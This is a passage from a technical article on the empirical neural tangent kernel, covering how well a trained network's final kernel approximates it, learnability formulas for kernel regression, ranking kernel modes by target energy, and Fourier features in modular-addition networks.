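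*Finding features in neural networks with the empirical NTK* (2025), a blog post that accompanies Lin's paper, distinguishes the hypothesis from the theorem about infinitely wide networks. The theorem uses the kernel at the random initial weights, while the hypothesis uses the final kernel, which can reflect what the network learned. The common objection that kernel theories leave out feature learning therefore doesn't rule out the hypothesis.

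### When the final kernel would be enough

With K_t and g_t for the kernel and the loss derivatives at step t, adding up the one-step changes in the output on an input x gives

f_T(x) ≈ f_0(x) − η Σ_t K_t(x, X) g_t.

A trained network is approximately a kernel machine, but one that depends on the kernel at every step of training. The empirical NTK hypothesis is that the kernel at the end of training can replace this history.

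The replacement is harmless if the network's output starts at zero, every kernel during training is a multiple of the final one (K_t = c_t K), and the trained network fits its targets y exactly. The first two conditions give f_T(x) = K(x, X) a, where a = −η Σ_t c_t g_t is the same for every x. The exact fit gives K a = y, so a = K^(−1) y, which is the kernel regression formula. The kernel can therefore grow enormously during training without spoiling the prediction, but it can't change shape while the errors are still large.

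There is some evidence that real networks come close to this. In *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Canatar and Pehlevan (2022) summarise a result by Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan that, under certain conditions, the trained network's output equals that of kernel regression with the final kernel. Much of the practice of checking this on ordinary image classifiers comes from Fort and colleagues. According to Loo and colleagues, they found that the kernel changes rapidly and chaotically until some fairly early epoch, after which the network trains much like its linearised version.

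Loo and colleagues tracked the change with a distance that ignores overall size:

D(K_1, K_2) = 1 − tr(K_1^T K_2) / (‖K_1‖ ‖K_2‖).

The distance is zero when one kernel is a positive multiple of the other, so it ignores changes in scale, which don't matter here. In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs, the trace kernel was close to its final form within 30 epochs. But the same experiments suggest that the networks had already done much of their fitting by then, so this result is not reassuring.

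### Building a fair stand-in

One can compute the kernel predictor from the regression formula, or train a linearised network by gradient descent, which avoids inverting a large matrix. Loo and colleagues stopped ordinary training at a chosen epoch, linearised the network around its weights at that point, and trained the linear model for another 100 epochs.

The plain linearised network is a weak test late in training because it includes the original network's output, so it starts with that network's accuracy and has few errors left to correct. Loo and colleagues measured the size of the newly learned term relative to the original output and found that this ratio peaked when they linearised at around epoch 10 to 15. By epoch 30 the new term was very small. The network had essentially fitted its data by then, while the kernel was still settling.

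The centred network is a more demanding test because its output starts at zero for every input, so its classifier must come from the gradients alone.

Even so, if a network ends in a linear layer, the centred network can always express the trained network's function. Each output is a weighted sum of the last hidden activations, which are also the gradient with respect to the output weights. The centred network therefore reproduces the trained network on every input if its weight change equals the trained output weights (and biases, if there are any) and is zero in the other layers. This is why the two-weight network in the worked example had an exact kernel predictor. However, fitting the training labels may not lead to this function.

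The same argument applies to the last-layer kernel, so it is the natural baseline. If it matches the network as well as the full kernel does, the full kernel's match is not evidence that gradients in the earlier layers add anything.

A good fit to the training data is weak evidence that the kernel describes the network. Suppose we fit the predictor for the two-weight network to the input 1 alone, where the network outputs 1/2. The resulting predictor, (x + x²)/4, is correct at 1, but gives 1.5 instead of 2 at the input 2, and 0 instead of 0.5 at the input −1. Adding the input 2 to the training data makes the predictor exact everywhere. The predictor should therefore be compared with the network on held-out inputs, and fitted to as much of the training set as possible. A predictor fitted only to the few hundred inputs chosen for the eigenvectors may fail for lack of data, even if the kernel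 is suitable.

Small implementation choices can also ruin the comparison. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales activations with running averages. Loo and colleagues froze these averages because otherwise the gradients that define the linear model would keep changing. In one experiment on a network trained for ten epochs, the centred model reached 81.73% accuracy with the averages frozen and 30.80% with them unfrozen. The kernel distance between the start and end of the unfrozen run was only 0.0012.

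Researchers sometimes report how well the kernel aligns with the labels. This is easier to compute than a fitted predictor, but it doesn't test whether the kernel's predictions match the network's. Canatar and Pehlevan found that the kernel of a small network approached the label pattern as the network trained on 10,000 MNIST images. Their experiments with activation kernels also show that high alignment can be misleading. In one ResNet, the kernels of the last two layers aligned almost perfectly with the training labels, yet the network reached only 75.2% test accuracy, compared with 94.7% for the best network.

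### Centred training on the final kernel

The centred ResNet-18 reached 34.11% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the initial kernel and 85.06% with the kernel after 100 epochs of ordinary training. Both figures are averages over three runs, with spreads of about one percentage point. The linear model that used the later kernel did not use the trained network's predictions, so the improvement of 51 points must come from how training changed the gradients.

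This is strong evidence that the final kernel contains features useful for the task. It is harder to judge from accuracy alone how close 85% comes to the network itself. For comparison, a ResNet-18 that Engel and colleagues took from another research group reached 93.07% on the same dataset, though it was trained differently. Other studies report closer matches. Engel and colleagues list four, including one by Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in which support vector machines using a trained network's kernel, or an approximation to it, equalled the network's test accuracy.

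### Similar accuracy, different function

Loo and colleagues also compared the models on adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to cause a mistake. No pixel value changed by more than 4/255 of its range. The ordinarily trained network classified essentially none of these images correctly, while the centred model built on its final kernel classified 41.41% correctly, with a spread of almost ten points between runs. Each model faced an attack designed against it, so the two respond very differently to small changes in their own input.

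They then asked whether images that fool one model also fool the other. Their score compares how far the attacks reduce the fully trained network's accuracy:

T = (A_clean − A_transferred) / (A_clean − A_own).

A_clean is the network's accuracy on unaltered images, A_own its accuracy on attacks made for it, and A_transferred its accuracy on attacks made for the other model. A score of 1 means the transferred attacks work as well as the network's own, and 0 means they have no effect. Attacks on plain linearised models transferred about as well as attacks on the ordinary network at the same stage of training, but attacks on centred models were far less effective. Loo and colleagues take this as a sign that the kernel and the fully trained network do not necessarily use the same features.

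One explanation comes from the formula for the training history, in which the early kernels contribute most to the final function because the errors are largest early in training. Loo and colleagues similarly argue that the network's vulnerability comes from its early kernels, and that the more robust late kernel contributes little because the network has already fitted the data by then. Consistent with this, the transfer of attacks to the fully trained network rose sharply over the first 15 epochs and then slowly declined. A kernel from early in training may therefore describe the finished network's adversarial behaviour better than the final kernel does.

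Loo and colleagues point out that their attack was designed to fool ordinary networks and that nobody has shown it to be effective against centred ones. If it is less effective against centred networks, the 41% figure is too high. This could also explain the low transfer scores, since images that barely fool the model they were made for are unlikely to fool another.

Another experiment shows that a model with a fixed kernel and a network whose kernel barely changes can have almost the same accuracy on unaltered images but compute different functions. The experiment started from a network that had undergone ten epochs of adversarial training (training on attacked images), then continued training on ordinary images in different ways. The centred linear model ended at 81.73% accuracy on unaltered images. Two versions that subtracted the starting output in the same way but let the weights move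 as usual ended at 82.11% and 82.21%, and their kernels moved by distances of only 0.014 and 0.029. Under attack, however, the linear model scored 62.09% and the other two about 45%.

Even a fixed kernel can produce different functions. Loo and colleagues took the final kernel of the ordinarily trained network and trained two centred models on it, one with unaltered images and the other with attacked ones. On unaltered test images, the first model reached 85.06% and the second 84.85%, but under attack they reached 41.41% and 76.15%. The models have the same modes because they share a kernel, but they use them in different amounts. Describing a network's function therefore requires knowing how much of its output lies along each mode, as well as which modes are the leading ones.

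### Agreement example by example

Accuracy is a limited test because it doesn't show which examples a model gets right. The ResNet-18 that Engel and colleagues studied misclassified 6.93% of test images, and its kernel approximation misclassified about 7.2%. If the two misclassified entirely different images, they would disagree on about 14% of the test set despite having nearly equal accuracy.

Engel and colleagues therefore compared the two models on individual examples. They trained a linear classifier on the same labels as the network, using each input's kernel similarities to the training inputs as features. For each model, they ranked the test examples by the probability the model assigned to the correct class. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of example pairs that both models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ is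 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

With the trace kernel, τ was between 0.70 and 0.88 for eight combinations of network and dataset. Ignoring ties, the network and its stand-in ordered 85% to 94% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% expected by chance. The combinations included image networks and BERT, a language model that Engel and colleagues adapted to judge whether sentences are grammatical. The agreement is substantial but well short of complete, which the accuracy figures don't show. One small network scored 99.64% on a version of MNIST and its stand-in came within 0.03 percentage points of it, yet τ was only 0.708.

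τ also depends on the choice of kernel. For the ResNet-18, it was 0.776 with the trace kernel after dividing by gradient norms, 0.658 without that division, 0.630 with the last-layer kernel, and 0.407 with a randomly projected version of the pseudo-NTK. All four stand-ins came within 0.52 points of the network's accuracy, so comparing accuracies would not have revealed these differences.

Dividing the kernel by gradient norms changes its eigenvectors as well as its eigenvalues, so the normalised and unnormalised kernels have different modes. A good score for the normalised kernel is therefore not evidence that the unnormalised kernel's modes describe the network, and the test has to use the same kernel as the decomposition. For BERT, the score was 0.81 with normalisation and about 0.5 without.

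Kendall's τ measures only how similarly the stand-in and the network rank examples by a single probability, so a stand-in that is consistently less confident than the network can still score 1. It also doesn't measure whether the two models pick the same wrong class. Engel and colleagues therefore measured how often both models misclassify the same example as the same class. On BERT, this measure reversed the ranking of the kernels. The last-layer kernel scored 0.91 and the normalised trace kernel 0.67, although their τ values were 0.52 and 0.81. So which kernel describes a network better can depend on the kind of agreement measured.

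Their hardest test used a network with a hidden trigger. They placed a yellow square in a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabeled those images as a fixed target class. The trained network then gave the target label to new images with a yellow square. A stand-in that captures what the network learned should do the same.

| Kernel | τ, clean images | Accuracy gap, clean | τ, images with square | Accuracy gap, with square |
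|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace, normalised | 0.643 | +0.45 | 0.569 | +0.09 |
| Trace, unnormalised | 0.344 | +0.87 | 0.125 | +0.13 |
| Pseudo-NTK, projected and normalised | 0.554 | +0.07 | 0.665 | −1.3 |
| Last layer only | 0.552 | −3.50 | 0.454 | −81.25 |

Each accuracy gap is the stand-in's accuracy minus the network's, in percentage points. The last-layer kernel's gap is only 3.5 points on clean images but 81 points on images with the square, so the stand-in almost completely missed the trigger. This kernel could have expressed the network's function exactly, but fitting the labels did not find that function. The unnormalised trace kernel's failure is less visible because its accuracy on images with the square is within 0.13 points of the network's, but its ranking of those images is almost unrelated to the network's.

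Computing time needn't prevent these checks. The full trace kernel for the ResNet-18 took 389 hours on one graphics processor, but the randomly projected version took 1.12 hours and still gave a τ of 0.737. For BERT, random projection cut the time from 1,200 hours to 22 minutes.

### Fine-tuned language models

For larger language models, *Finding features in neural networks with the empirical NTK* describes evidence from fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a specific task. Malladi and colleagues computed the kernel at the pretrained weights and found that kernel regression with it tracked the results of fine-tuning on a selection of tasks.

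This is closer to the original lazy argument than to the empirical NTK hypothesis, because the kernel is taken before the training whose result it predicts. The result suggests that the pretrained model's gradients already contain features useful for those tasks. The blog post notes that Malladi and colleagues do not claim that the kernel approximates the whole model, so their result gives little reason to treat the modes of a pretrained model such as Gemma-3-270M as a summary of how it predicts text.

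### How much agreement is enough

None of these measures has a natural threshold, and how much agreement is needed depends on the claim. Good held-out accuracy supports the claim that the kernel contains features sufficient for the task. To support the claim that the kernel predictor summarises this particular network, the predictor must agree with the network on individual examples, and do so more closely than the last-layer kernel does. Even then, the claim covers only inputs like those tested, so someone who wants to explain a hidden trigger with modes has to show that the predictor responds to the trigger as the network does.

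A truncated kernel can lose a feature that the full kernel reproduces, as happened with the two-weight network. If an explanation uses only the top modes, one should therefore repeat the comparison with only those modes.

Even when the kernel's predictor is poor, the modes still describe exactly how the outputs respond to small weight changes, and the similarities behind them can be informative. In the trigger experiment, Engel and colleagues flagged a test image as altered if at least three of its five most similar training images contained the square. With the unnormalised trace kernel, 99.99% of the flagged images were altered, and the method found 99.97% of the altered ones, although the same kernel's predictor had a τ of 0.125 on those images.

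The transformer in Lin's experiments is outside the lazy regime, and it minimises cross-entropy rather than the squared error that the kernel formula assumes. Lin therefore writes that the theory "should be taken only as initial motivation" and compares the modes directly with known features. A match is evidence for a mode even if the predictor is poor. But without a good predictor, a large eigenvalue is no reason to think the network uses a mode, so each mode needs its own evidence.

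## Ranking modes by their contribution to generalisation

A mode's contribution to good predictions on new data depends on how much of the target lies along it and how much of that component the predictor recovers from its training examples. The eigenvalue measures how easily regression learns the mode's pattern, so it affects only the recovery. Even the mode with the largest eigenvalue can contribute nothing, if the target has no component along it.

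*Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) splits the expected test error of kernel regression into one term per mode. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) derives equivalent formulas more simply.

### Eigenvalue, target coefficient and recovered coefficient

In this theory a mode is a function defined on every possible input. Let φ_i be mode i, scaled so that its average square over the data is 1, and let λ_i be its eigenvalue. On a large sample of N inputs, φ_i(x_j) is about √N times the eigenvector entry u_i(x_j), and λ_i is about the matrix eigenvalue divided by N. The target is then a mixture of modes,

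f(x) = Σ_i c_i φ_i(x),

where the target coefficient c_i is the average of f(x) φ_i(x) over the data. The predictor has coefficients of its own, the recovered coefficients ĉ_i. Without label noise, its squared error on new inputs is Σ_i (c_i − ĉ_i)².

Relabelling the data changes the target coefficients but not the eigenvalues, because a fixed kernel does not depend on the labels. The eigenvalues alone therefore cannot show which modes matter for a task. The recovered coefficients depend on both the eigenvalues and the target coefficients.

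### Learnability

From n labelled examples, kernel regression with ridge parameter δ predicts

f̂(x) = K(x, X) (K + δI)^(−1) y.

With δ = 0 this is the earlier regression formula. With a positive ridge, the predictor is smoother but no longer fits the training data exactly.

The learnability L_i is the fraction of mode i's coefficient that regression recovers, averaged over training sets of size n. Simon and colleagues derive

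L_i = λ_i / (λ_i + κ),

where κ is a positive number, the same for every mode, that solves

n = Σ_i L_i + δ/κ.

So κ acts as a threshold. Regression recovers half of a mode whose eigenvalue equals κ, 91% of one whose eigenvalue is ten times κ, and 9% of one whose eigenvalue is a tenth of κ. More data lowers the threshold and a larger ridge raises it.

Multiplying the last equation by κ/n gives a more intuitive form:

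κ = [δ + Σ_i λ_i (1 − L_i)] / n.

The sum is the part of the spectrum that regression has not yet learned, and it has the same effect as extra ridge. *Learning curves for deep neural networks* (Cohen, Malka and Ringel, 2020) discusses an older approximation that leaves out this sum and sets κ to δ/n. With no ridge, this approximation wrongly predicts perfect recovery of the target from a single example.

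The same formula can account for training time, because stopping gradient descent early has nearly the same effect as a ridge penalty. When training is short, the stopping time largely determines κ and extra data hardly helps, but when training is long, the amount of data determines κ.

### A fixed total

The learnabilities obey a conservation law: with no ridge, they add up to exactly n. The reason is short. Let Φ be the matrix with entries φ_i(x_j), and let Λ be the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, so that K = Φ^T Λ Φ. The recovered coefficients are a linear function of the target coefficients, ĉ = Tc, with

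T = Λ Φ (K + δI)^(−1) Φ^T.

The diagonal entry T_ii is the fraction of mode i that regression recovers when mode i is the whole target. The order of multiplication inside a trace can rotate without changing its value, so

tr T = tr[K (K + δI)^(−1)],

which is n when δ = 0 and less than n otherwise. This holds for every training set with an invertible kernel matrix, not only on average.

Simon and colleagues illustrated the law on a circle of ten points. They took each of the ten modes in turn as the target and measured how much of it a model recovered after training on n of the points. The ten amounts summed to n exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide networks.

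No kernel therefore generalises well on every target. Raising one eigenvalue increases that mode's learnability and can only lower the others'. If training improves a network's kernel, it must do so by moving learnability towards modes that the target contains.

### Test error and a three-mode example

If the labels carry noise of variance ε², the predicted test error is

E = E_0 [Σ_i (1 − L_i)² c_i² + ε²], with E_0 = n / (n − Σ_i L_i²).

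The expression in brackets is the error of the average predictor, whose coefficients are L_i c_i. The factor E_0 is greater than 1 and accounts for the variation between training sets.

To see what one mode contributes, set its coefficient in the predictor to zero. The squared error then rises by c_i² − (c_i − ĉ_i)², or

2 c_i ĉ_i − ĉ_i².

For the average predictor, removing mode i raises the error by c_i² L_i (2 − L_i). If the target has no component along the mode, removing it changes the error by −ĉ_i², so the predictions improve.

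Consider a kernel with eigenvalues 10, 1 and 0.1 and a noise-free target with coefficients 1, 2 and 0.5. With two examples and a ridge of 0.5, κ is exactly 1, since the learnabilities sum to 1.5 and δ/κ supplies the remaining 0.5. (The theory is meant for larger training sets, so these numbers only illustrate the formulas.)

| Mode | Eigenvalue | Target coefficient | Learnability | Recovered coefficient | Rise in error if removed |
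|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The second mode contributes most to generalisation, although its eigenvalue is a tenth of the first mode's. Regression recovers only half of the target's component along the second mode, but that component is large. An analysis that kept only the first mode would miss the largest part of what the predictor gets right.

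The order depends on the amount of data and the ridge as well as on the kernel and the target. The first two recovered coefficients are equal at κ = 1.25, and the first mode's is larger above that value. With two examples, raising the ridge from 0.5 to just over 0.74 reverses their order. A ranking by recovered coefficients should therefore come with the amount of data and the ridge used.

The recovered coefficients in the table are also averages. Simon and colleagues predict that ĉ_i varies between training sets with standard deviation L_i √(E/n). Here the predicted error E is 2.65 (a predictor that always outputs zero has an error of 5.25), so the first coefficient has a mean of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 1.05. The standard deviation is proportional to the learnability L_i and does not depend on c_i. Easily learned modes therefore pick up the most spurious signal, even when the target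 does not contain them.

### Testing the formulas

Unlike the conservation law, the formulas for κ and the test error are not theorems. They assume squared loss, a kernel chosen in advance, and training examples drawn independently from the same distribution as the test inputs. Simon and colleagues also replace the mode functions with independent Gaussian variables that have the same statistics. They mention work showing that this replacement is not quite accurate in some noisy, low-dimensional problems.

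The Gaussian assumption seems to do little harm in practice. On the corners of a hypercube, where every coordinate is −1 or 1, the mode functions take only the values −1 and 1, which is far from Gaussian, but the predictions matched the measurements. Simon and colleagues also found good agreement on a circle, a sphere and pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, both for kernel regression and for trained networks with four hidden layers of 500 units. Bordelon and colleagues had earlier derived the same kind of formula in two ways, by tracking the effect of one added example and by using a method from statistical physics.

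Real networks are much narrower than the theory's infinite ones, so Simon and colleagues repeated a hypercube experiment at widths from infinity down to 20. The predictions remained informative down to width 50, and networks of every width learned low-frequency modes better than high-frequency ones. The experiment used the infinite-width kernel at the start of training, with that kernel's own modes as targets. It therefore shows that the initial kernel's ranking holds in narrow networks on these tasks, but it does not test the kernel at the end of training. The predictions were also less accurate at higher learning rates, which tend to change the kernel more.

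In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) tested generalised cross-validation, which estimates the test error of ridge regression from the training data alone. They found it accurate for representations taken from large networks, where more classical methods failed. According to Simon and colleagues, the tests included the empirical kernels of ResNets on CIFAR-100, and the estimator should be accurate in the same cases as Simon and colleagues' formulas. The results are therefore evidence that those formulas hold for empirical kernels.

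The connection also gives a practical way to find κ. Comparing the trace of T with the equation for κ yields

κ ≈ 1 / tr[(K + δI)^(−1)],

where K is the ordinary n × n kernel matrix on the training inputs. Simon and colleagues' formula for the training error then gives a predicted test error of (nκ/δ)² times the training error, which is the cross-validation estimate. Nobody needs to know the full spectrum to use it.

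### Cumulative target energy

The squared coefficient c_i² is the target's energy along mode i. Ordering the modes by eigenvalue and adding up their energies gives the cumulative target energy,

C(k) = (c_1² + … + c_k²) / Σ_i c_i²,

the fraction of the target that lies along the first k modes. In the three-mode example it is 0.19, 0.95 and 1.

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020) introduced this curve in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* as a measure of how well a kernel suits a task. They showed that, on the same data and without label noise, a target whose curve is at least as high as another's at every k has a lower test error relative to its total energy, for any number of examples.

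Their experiments show that this curve can differ between tasks even when the eigenvalues are similar. With the kernel of a wide two-layer network, the eigenvalues were very similar for telling MNIST 0s from 1s and 8s from 9s, but the error fell faster for 0 and 1, as did the share of the target outside the leading modes. With a Gaussian kernel, MNIST and CIFAR-10 also had similar eigenvalues but very different energy curves. Someone looking only at the eigenvalues would have expected the tasks to be about equally hard.

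Canatar and colleagues also found that energy along modes with eigenvalue zero acts as noise. Regression cannot learn it, and it disturbs the coefficients of the modes that regression can learn. If the curve plateaus below 1, the gap shows how much of the task the kernel cannot express.

### What happens in trained networks

Training can concentrate a target's energy in very few modes. Fan and Wang (2020), in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained a network with three hidden layers of 800 units on 1,000 points whose labels came from a single artificial neuron. After training, a few eigenvalues stood far above the rest in both the eNTK and the last-layer kernel, which they call the conjugate kernel. The top two eigenvectors of the conjugate kernel accounted for 96% of the variance of the training labels. They give no such percentage for the eNTK.

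Fan and Wang repeated the analysis of the conjugate kernel for a network that distinguished aeroplanes from cars in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. A linear classifier that used only the top two components of the last-layer activations got 51.4% of the training labels right before the network was trained and 96.8% after. Accuracy started low partly because they had removed the five leading principal components of the images to keep the untrained kernel from predicting the labels.

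Both results, 96% and 96.8%, are for training labels. The aeroplane-and-car network classified 85.3% of test images correctly, and the synthetic network explained 81% of the variance of test labels. Fan and Wang did not score the top two components on test data, so it is unclear how well the two results would hold there.

In *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets*, Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues (2021) ran a test on new data using the eNTK itself. They started with an artificial task in which each input has d random coordinates and only one determines the label. They used a network with one hidden layer and scaled down its output, so that the weights had to move far and the network learned features.

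The hidden units' weights on the informative coordinate grew larger than those on the others by a factor of about √p, where p is the number of training examples. As this factor grows, the kernel approaches the form

K(x, z) = K_1(x_∥, z_∥) + K_2(x_∥, z_∥) (x_⊥ · z_⊥),

where x_∥ is the informative coordinate and x_⊥ stands for all the others. The modes of K_1 depend only on the informative coordinate, so they can match the labels closely. Before training the kernel treats all directions alike, and in high dimensions its leading modes say little about any single coordinate.

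Paccolat and colleagues then froze the kernel as it was before and after training, and used each version to fit a new predictor to fresh examples. The final kernel did much better than the initial one and about as well as the network itself.

They found the same pattern in a network with 16 convolutional layers that classified MNIST digits as odd or even. The network's test error fell roughly as p^(−0.5), and the initial kernel's as p^(−0.3). Four times as much data thus halved the network's error but cut the initial kernel's by only about a third. The final kernel again performed about as well as the network, while the last-layer kernel performed well but generally somewhat worse than the final kernel. This suggests that gradients in the earlier layers carry useful information that the last activations lack.

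Paccolat and colleagues saw no clear trend in label energy among the top ten modes of the initial kernel. After training, most of the label energy lay along the first mode, and for MNIST the second mode also had a sizeable share. Ranking the trained kernel's modes by eigenvalue here gives nearly the same order as ranking them by usefulness, but that is a result of feature learning on these two-class tasks and might not hold elsewhere.

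Paccolat and colleagues fitted their predictors with the hinge loss, which penalises only examples that are misclassified or too close to the boundary. The learnability formulas assume squared loss, so they explain the improvement only qualitatively.

### A ranking on held-out data

A practical ranking needs labelled inputs that played no part in training the network:

1. Choose M such inputs and compute the leading eigenvectors of the kernel on them.
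2. Subtract the mean from the labels, giving a vector y.
3. Compute each mode's share of the energy, (u_i · y)² / ‖y‖².
4. Add the shares in order of eigenvalue and plot the running total against k/M, the total expected for a random target.

With 1,000 inputs, ten modes would hold about 1% of a random target's energy, so even a modest share in the top ten is meaningful. The weights contain no information about these labels, so memorisation cannot inflate the result.

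Subtracting the mean matters when the classes are unbalanced. If a tenth of the labels are 1 and the rest are −1, their mean is −0.8, and without the subtraction a constant mode would hold 64% of the energy without distinguishing any inputs. With several classes, the calculation can use one label vector per class, since a mode may matter for one class and not for the others.

When modes have nearly equal eigenvalues, their individual contributions are unstable and the running total is stable only at the end of the group, so it makes sense to read the cumulative curve at spectral gaps.

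Each mode's share measures how much of the target lies along that mode. Multiplying the share by L_i (2 − L_i), with κ from the trace formula, gives an estimate of how much the mode contributes to a kernel predictor with a given training set and ridge. The ranking by this estimate differs most from the ranking by share for modes with eigenvalues near or below κ.

A researcher who has already computed the modes on one sample can extend them to new inputs with the functions F_i(x)/λ_i, where λ_i here is the eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, and rank them there. The extended modes are no longer exactly perpendicular, so the researcher should fit the labels to the first k of them by least squares and score the fit on further held-out inputs.

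A mode's label energy measures how useful it is for the task, which may differ from how much it contributes to the function the network computes. Replacing the labels with the network's own outputs on the held-out inputs measures that contribution. A mode with high output energy and low label energy points to a systematic error. A mode with high label energy may still not be a sensible feature, since it may depend on details that a tiny change to the input destroys.

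### A kernel fitted to its own labels

Ranking modes by training labels can put memorised patterns at the top. Suppose that a network ends by multiplying a single number h(x) by a weight b, so f(x) = b h(x). The two-weight network from the worked example has this form. The derivative of the output with respect to b is h(x), which equals f(x)/b, so the kernel contains the term

f(x) f(x′) / b².

Once the network fits its training labels exactly, this term equals y y^T / b² on the training inputs. Its only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue is the label pattern. If the rest of the kernel is comparatively small, the top mode is almost exactly the label pattern, so it holds almost all of the labels' energy.

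This argument doesn't depend on the labels being meaningful, so a network that has memorised random labels would show the same perfect alignment on its training inputs. On held-out inputs the term is still f(x) f(x′)/b², but the outputs no longer match the labels, and the mode's share of the energy drops to the squared correlation between outputs and labels. For random labels on M inputs, this share is about 1/M.

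Most networks have many last-layer units, so their outputs can spread over several modes. The same risk remains, because the last-layer activations can always reproduce the network's fit to its training labels. Fan and Wang's figures for training labels therefore don't show which modes generalise and which store the training set.

The learnability formulas can go wrong in the same way. They apply to a kernel chosen without using the labels, and n counts only the examples used for the regression. In the memorising network, all the training labels have influenced the kernel, so regression with a kernel close to y y^T could reproduce the whole training set from a few of its labels. With eigenvalues and coefficients measured on the training set, the formulas would give the label pattern a learnability near 1 and predict almost no test error, even though predictions on new inputs would be no better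 than chance.

A smaller version of this problem appears even when the kernel is independent of the labels. Simon and colleagues estimated eigenvalues and coefficients for image tasks from a pool of about 10,000 training images, which included the n examples used for the regression. Their formula averages the error over the whole pool, including those n examples, where the error is zero if there is no ridge. They therefore have to correct the result upwards. For 2,000 training examples in a pool of 10,000, the error on the remaining points is 25% higher than the average.

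Fresh data removes the difficulty, because the weights are fixed once training ends and the kernel can be treated as if it had been chosen before the new examples were drawn. The theory can then apply, provided that the eigenvalues, the target coefficients and the regression all use new data. The same holds for a pretrained network on a new task if the new labels played no part in its pretraining. *More Than a Toy* offers some support for the pretrained case, since it found empirical kernels a reasonable proxy for fine-tuning.

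Paccolat and colleagues met the main condition by fitting their frozen kernels to independent examples, but this makes their comparison with the network uneven. In the MNIST experiment, the network learned from p labels, while the final kernel's predictor drew on 2p, with p used to train the network and another p to fit the predictor. When error falls as p^(−0.5), doubling the data reduces it by 29%. The extra labels could therefore explain why the final kernel slightly outperformed the network at the largest training sizes. They are less likely to explain the final kernel's large advantage over the initial kernel, whose error falls by only about 19% when the data doubles.

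## Matching modes to features in networks whose algorithm is known

Even a mode with a large eigenvalue, or a large share of the labels' energy, is just a list of numbers, one for each input. Calling it a feature requires an independent account of what the network detects. Nobody has such an account for a large language model, and anyone who looks through enough patterns will find some that seem meaningful. Researchers therefore start with toy networks whose features are known, either because other people have already worked out the algorithm from the weights or because the experimenter built the features into the data. The list of features then exists before anyone computes a mode, so a proposed match can be shown to be wrong.

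### Modular addition

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock. The network receives two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. With p = 29, there are 29² = 841 possible pairs. Each number enters as a one-hot vector, a list of 29 entries with a 1 in the number's position and 0 elsewhere, so nothing in the input indicates that 7 comes after 6.

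Trained networks tend to solve this task with waves. For a frequency k, let ω_k = 2πk/p and place the number a on a circle at the angle ω_k a. Adding numbers then amounts to adding angles, and the wrap-around happens by itself. A candidate answer c gets the score

Σ_k cos(ω_k (a + b − c)).

If the sum runs over the frequencies 1 to 14, the correct answer scores 14 because every cosine equals 1. For any other answer, the cosines nearly cancel and the score is −1/2.

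Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, writes down weights that carry out this Fourier solution in a two-layer network whose hidden units square their input. The input to a hidden unit is cos(ωa + φ_1) + cos(ωb + φ_2), with phases φ_1 and φ_2 that vary from unit to unit. Squaring it produces a product of the two cosines, and

2 cos(ωa + φ_1) cos(ωb + φ_2) = cos(ω(a + b) + φ_1 + φ_2) + cos(ω(a − b) + φ_1 − φ_2).

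Each unit therefore computes a wave in a + b and, as a by-product, a wave in a − b. The output weights are waves in c with phase φ_1 + φ_2. This phase makes the terms in a + b − c add up across the units and the other terms cancel.

It is well established that trained networks use waves, but less certain that their weights follow this recipe exactly. Lin treats it as the exact solution that training reaches. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues studied the same architecture in *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) and remark that, in their experience, gradient descent did not seem to find this solution. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports the recipe's general form. In their network of 512 ReLU units with p = 23, each unit's weights settled on a single frequency, the units together covered all 11 frequencies, and the phases within each frequency were spread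 almost evenly. However, they trained on every possible pair and gave a and b the same input weights, so their setup differs slightly from Lin's.

Networks trained on this task often show grokking, a late jump from memorising to generalising. Lin's network, trained on 70% of the pairs, reached 100% accuracy on them while its accuracy on the remaining pairs was still near zero. Its test accuracy jumped to 100% only around epoch 90. Gromov found that plain full-batch gradient descent can produce grokking without explicit regularisation. Grokking is useful here because the same network passes through two states that both fit the training data, but only the later one gives correct answers on new pairs.

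### What chance would give

Here, a Fourier family means the sines and cosines of one quantity at all 14 frequencies, so each family has 28 members when p = 29. The overlap score measures how much of a family lies in the span of a group of modes, up to a maximum of 28.

With 56 modes and 841 pairs, a random subspace has no preferred direction, so on average it captures 56/841 of the squared length of each wave. Over the 28 waves, this adds up to the chance level of 1.86 given earlier.

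Random draws of this size vary by only about 0.06, so Lin's random controls also indicate that the kernel covered all 841 pairs. If it had covered only the 588 training pairs, the chance level would be 2.67.

Random subspaces are a weak baseline, however. Any pattern over the 841 pairs is a mixture of a constant and 840 waves, and these waves fall into 30 families of 28: one for b, and one each for a, a + b, a + 2b and so on up to a + 28b, which is the same as a − b. A kernel with enough symmetry has waves as its modes whether or not the network has learned anything, so it is more informative to check which of the 30 families come first.

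### Two cliffs in a one-layer network

Lin's network follows Gromov's design, with 58 inputs, 512 hidden units, 29 outputs and no biases. Lin trained it for 500 epochs with squared loss and AdamW. The eigenvalues of the final kernel, averaged over classes, have two cliffs, each at the end of a block of 56 modes, which is the number two Fourier families would have. With p = 19, 23 and 31, the blocks again had the predicted size, four times the number of frequencies.

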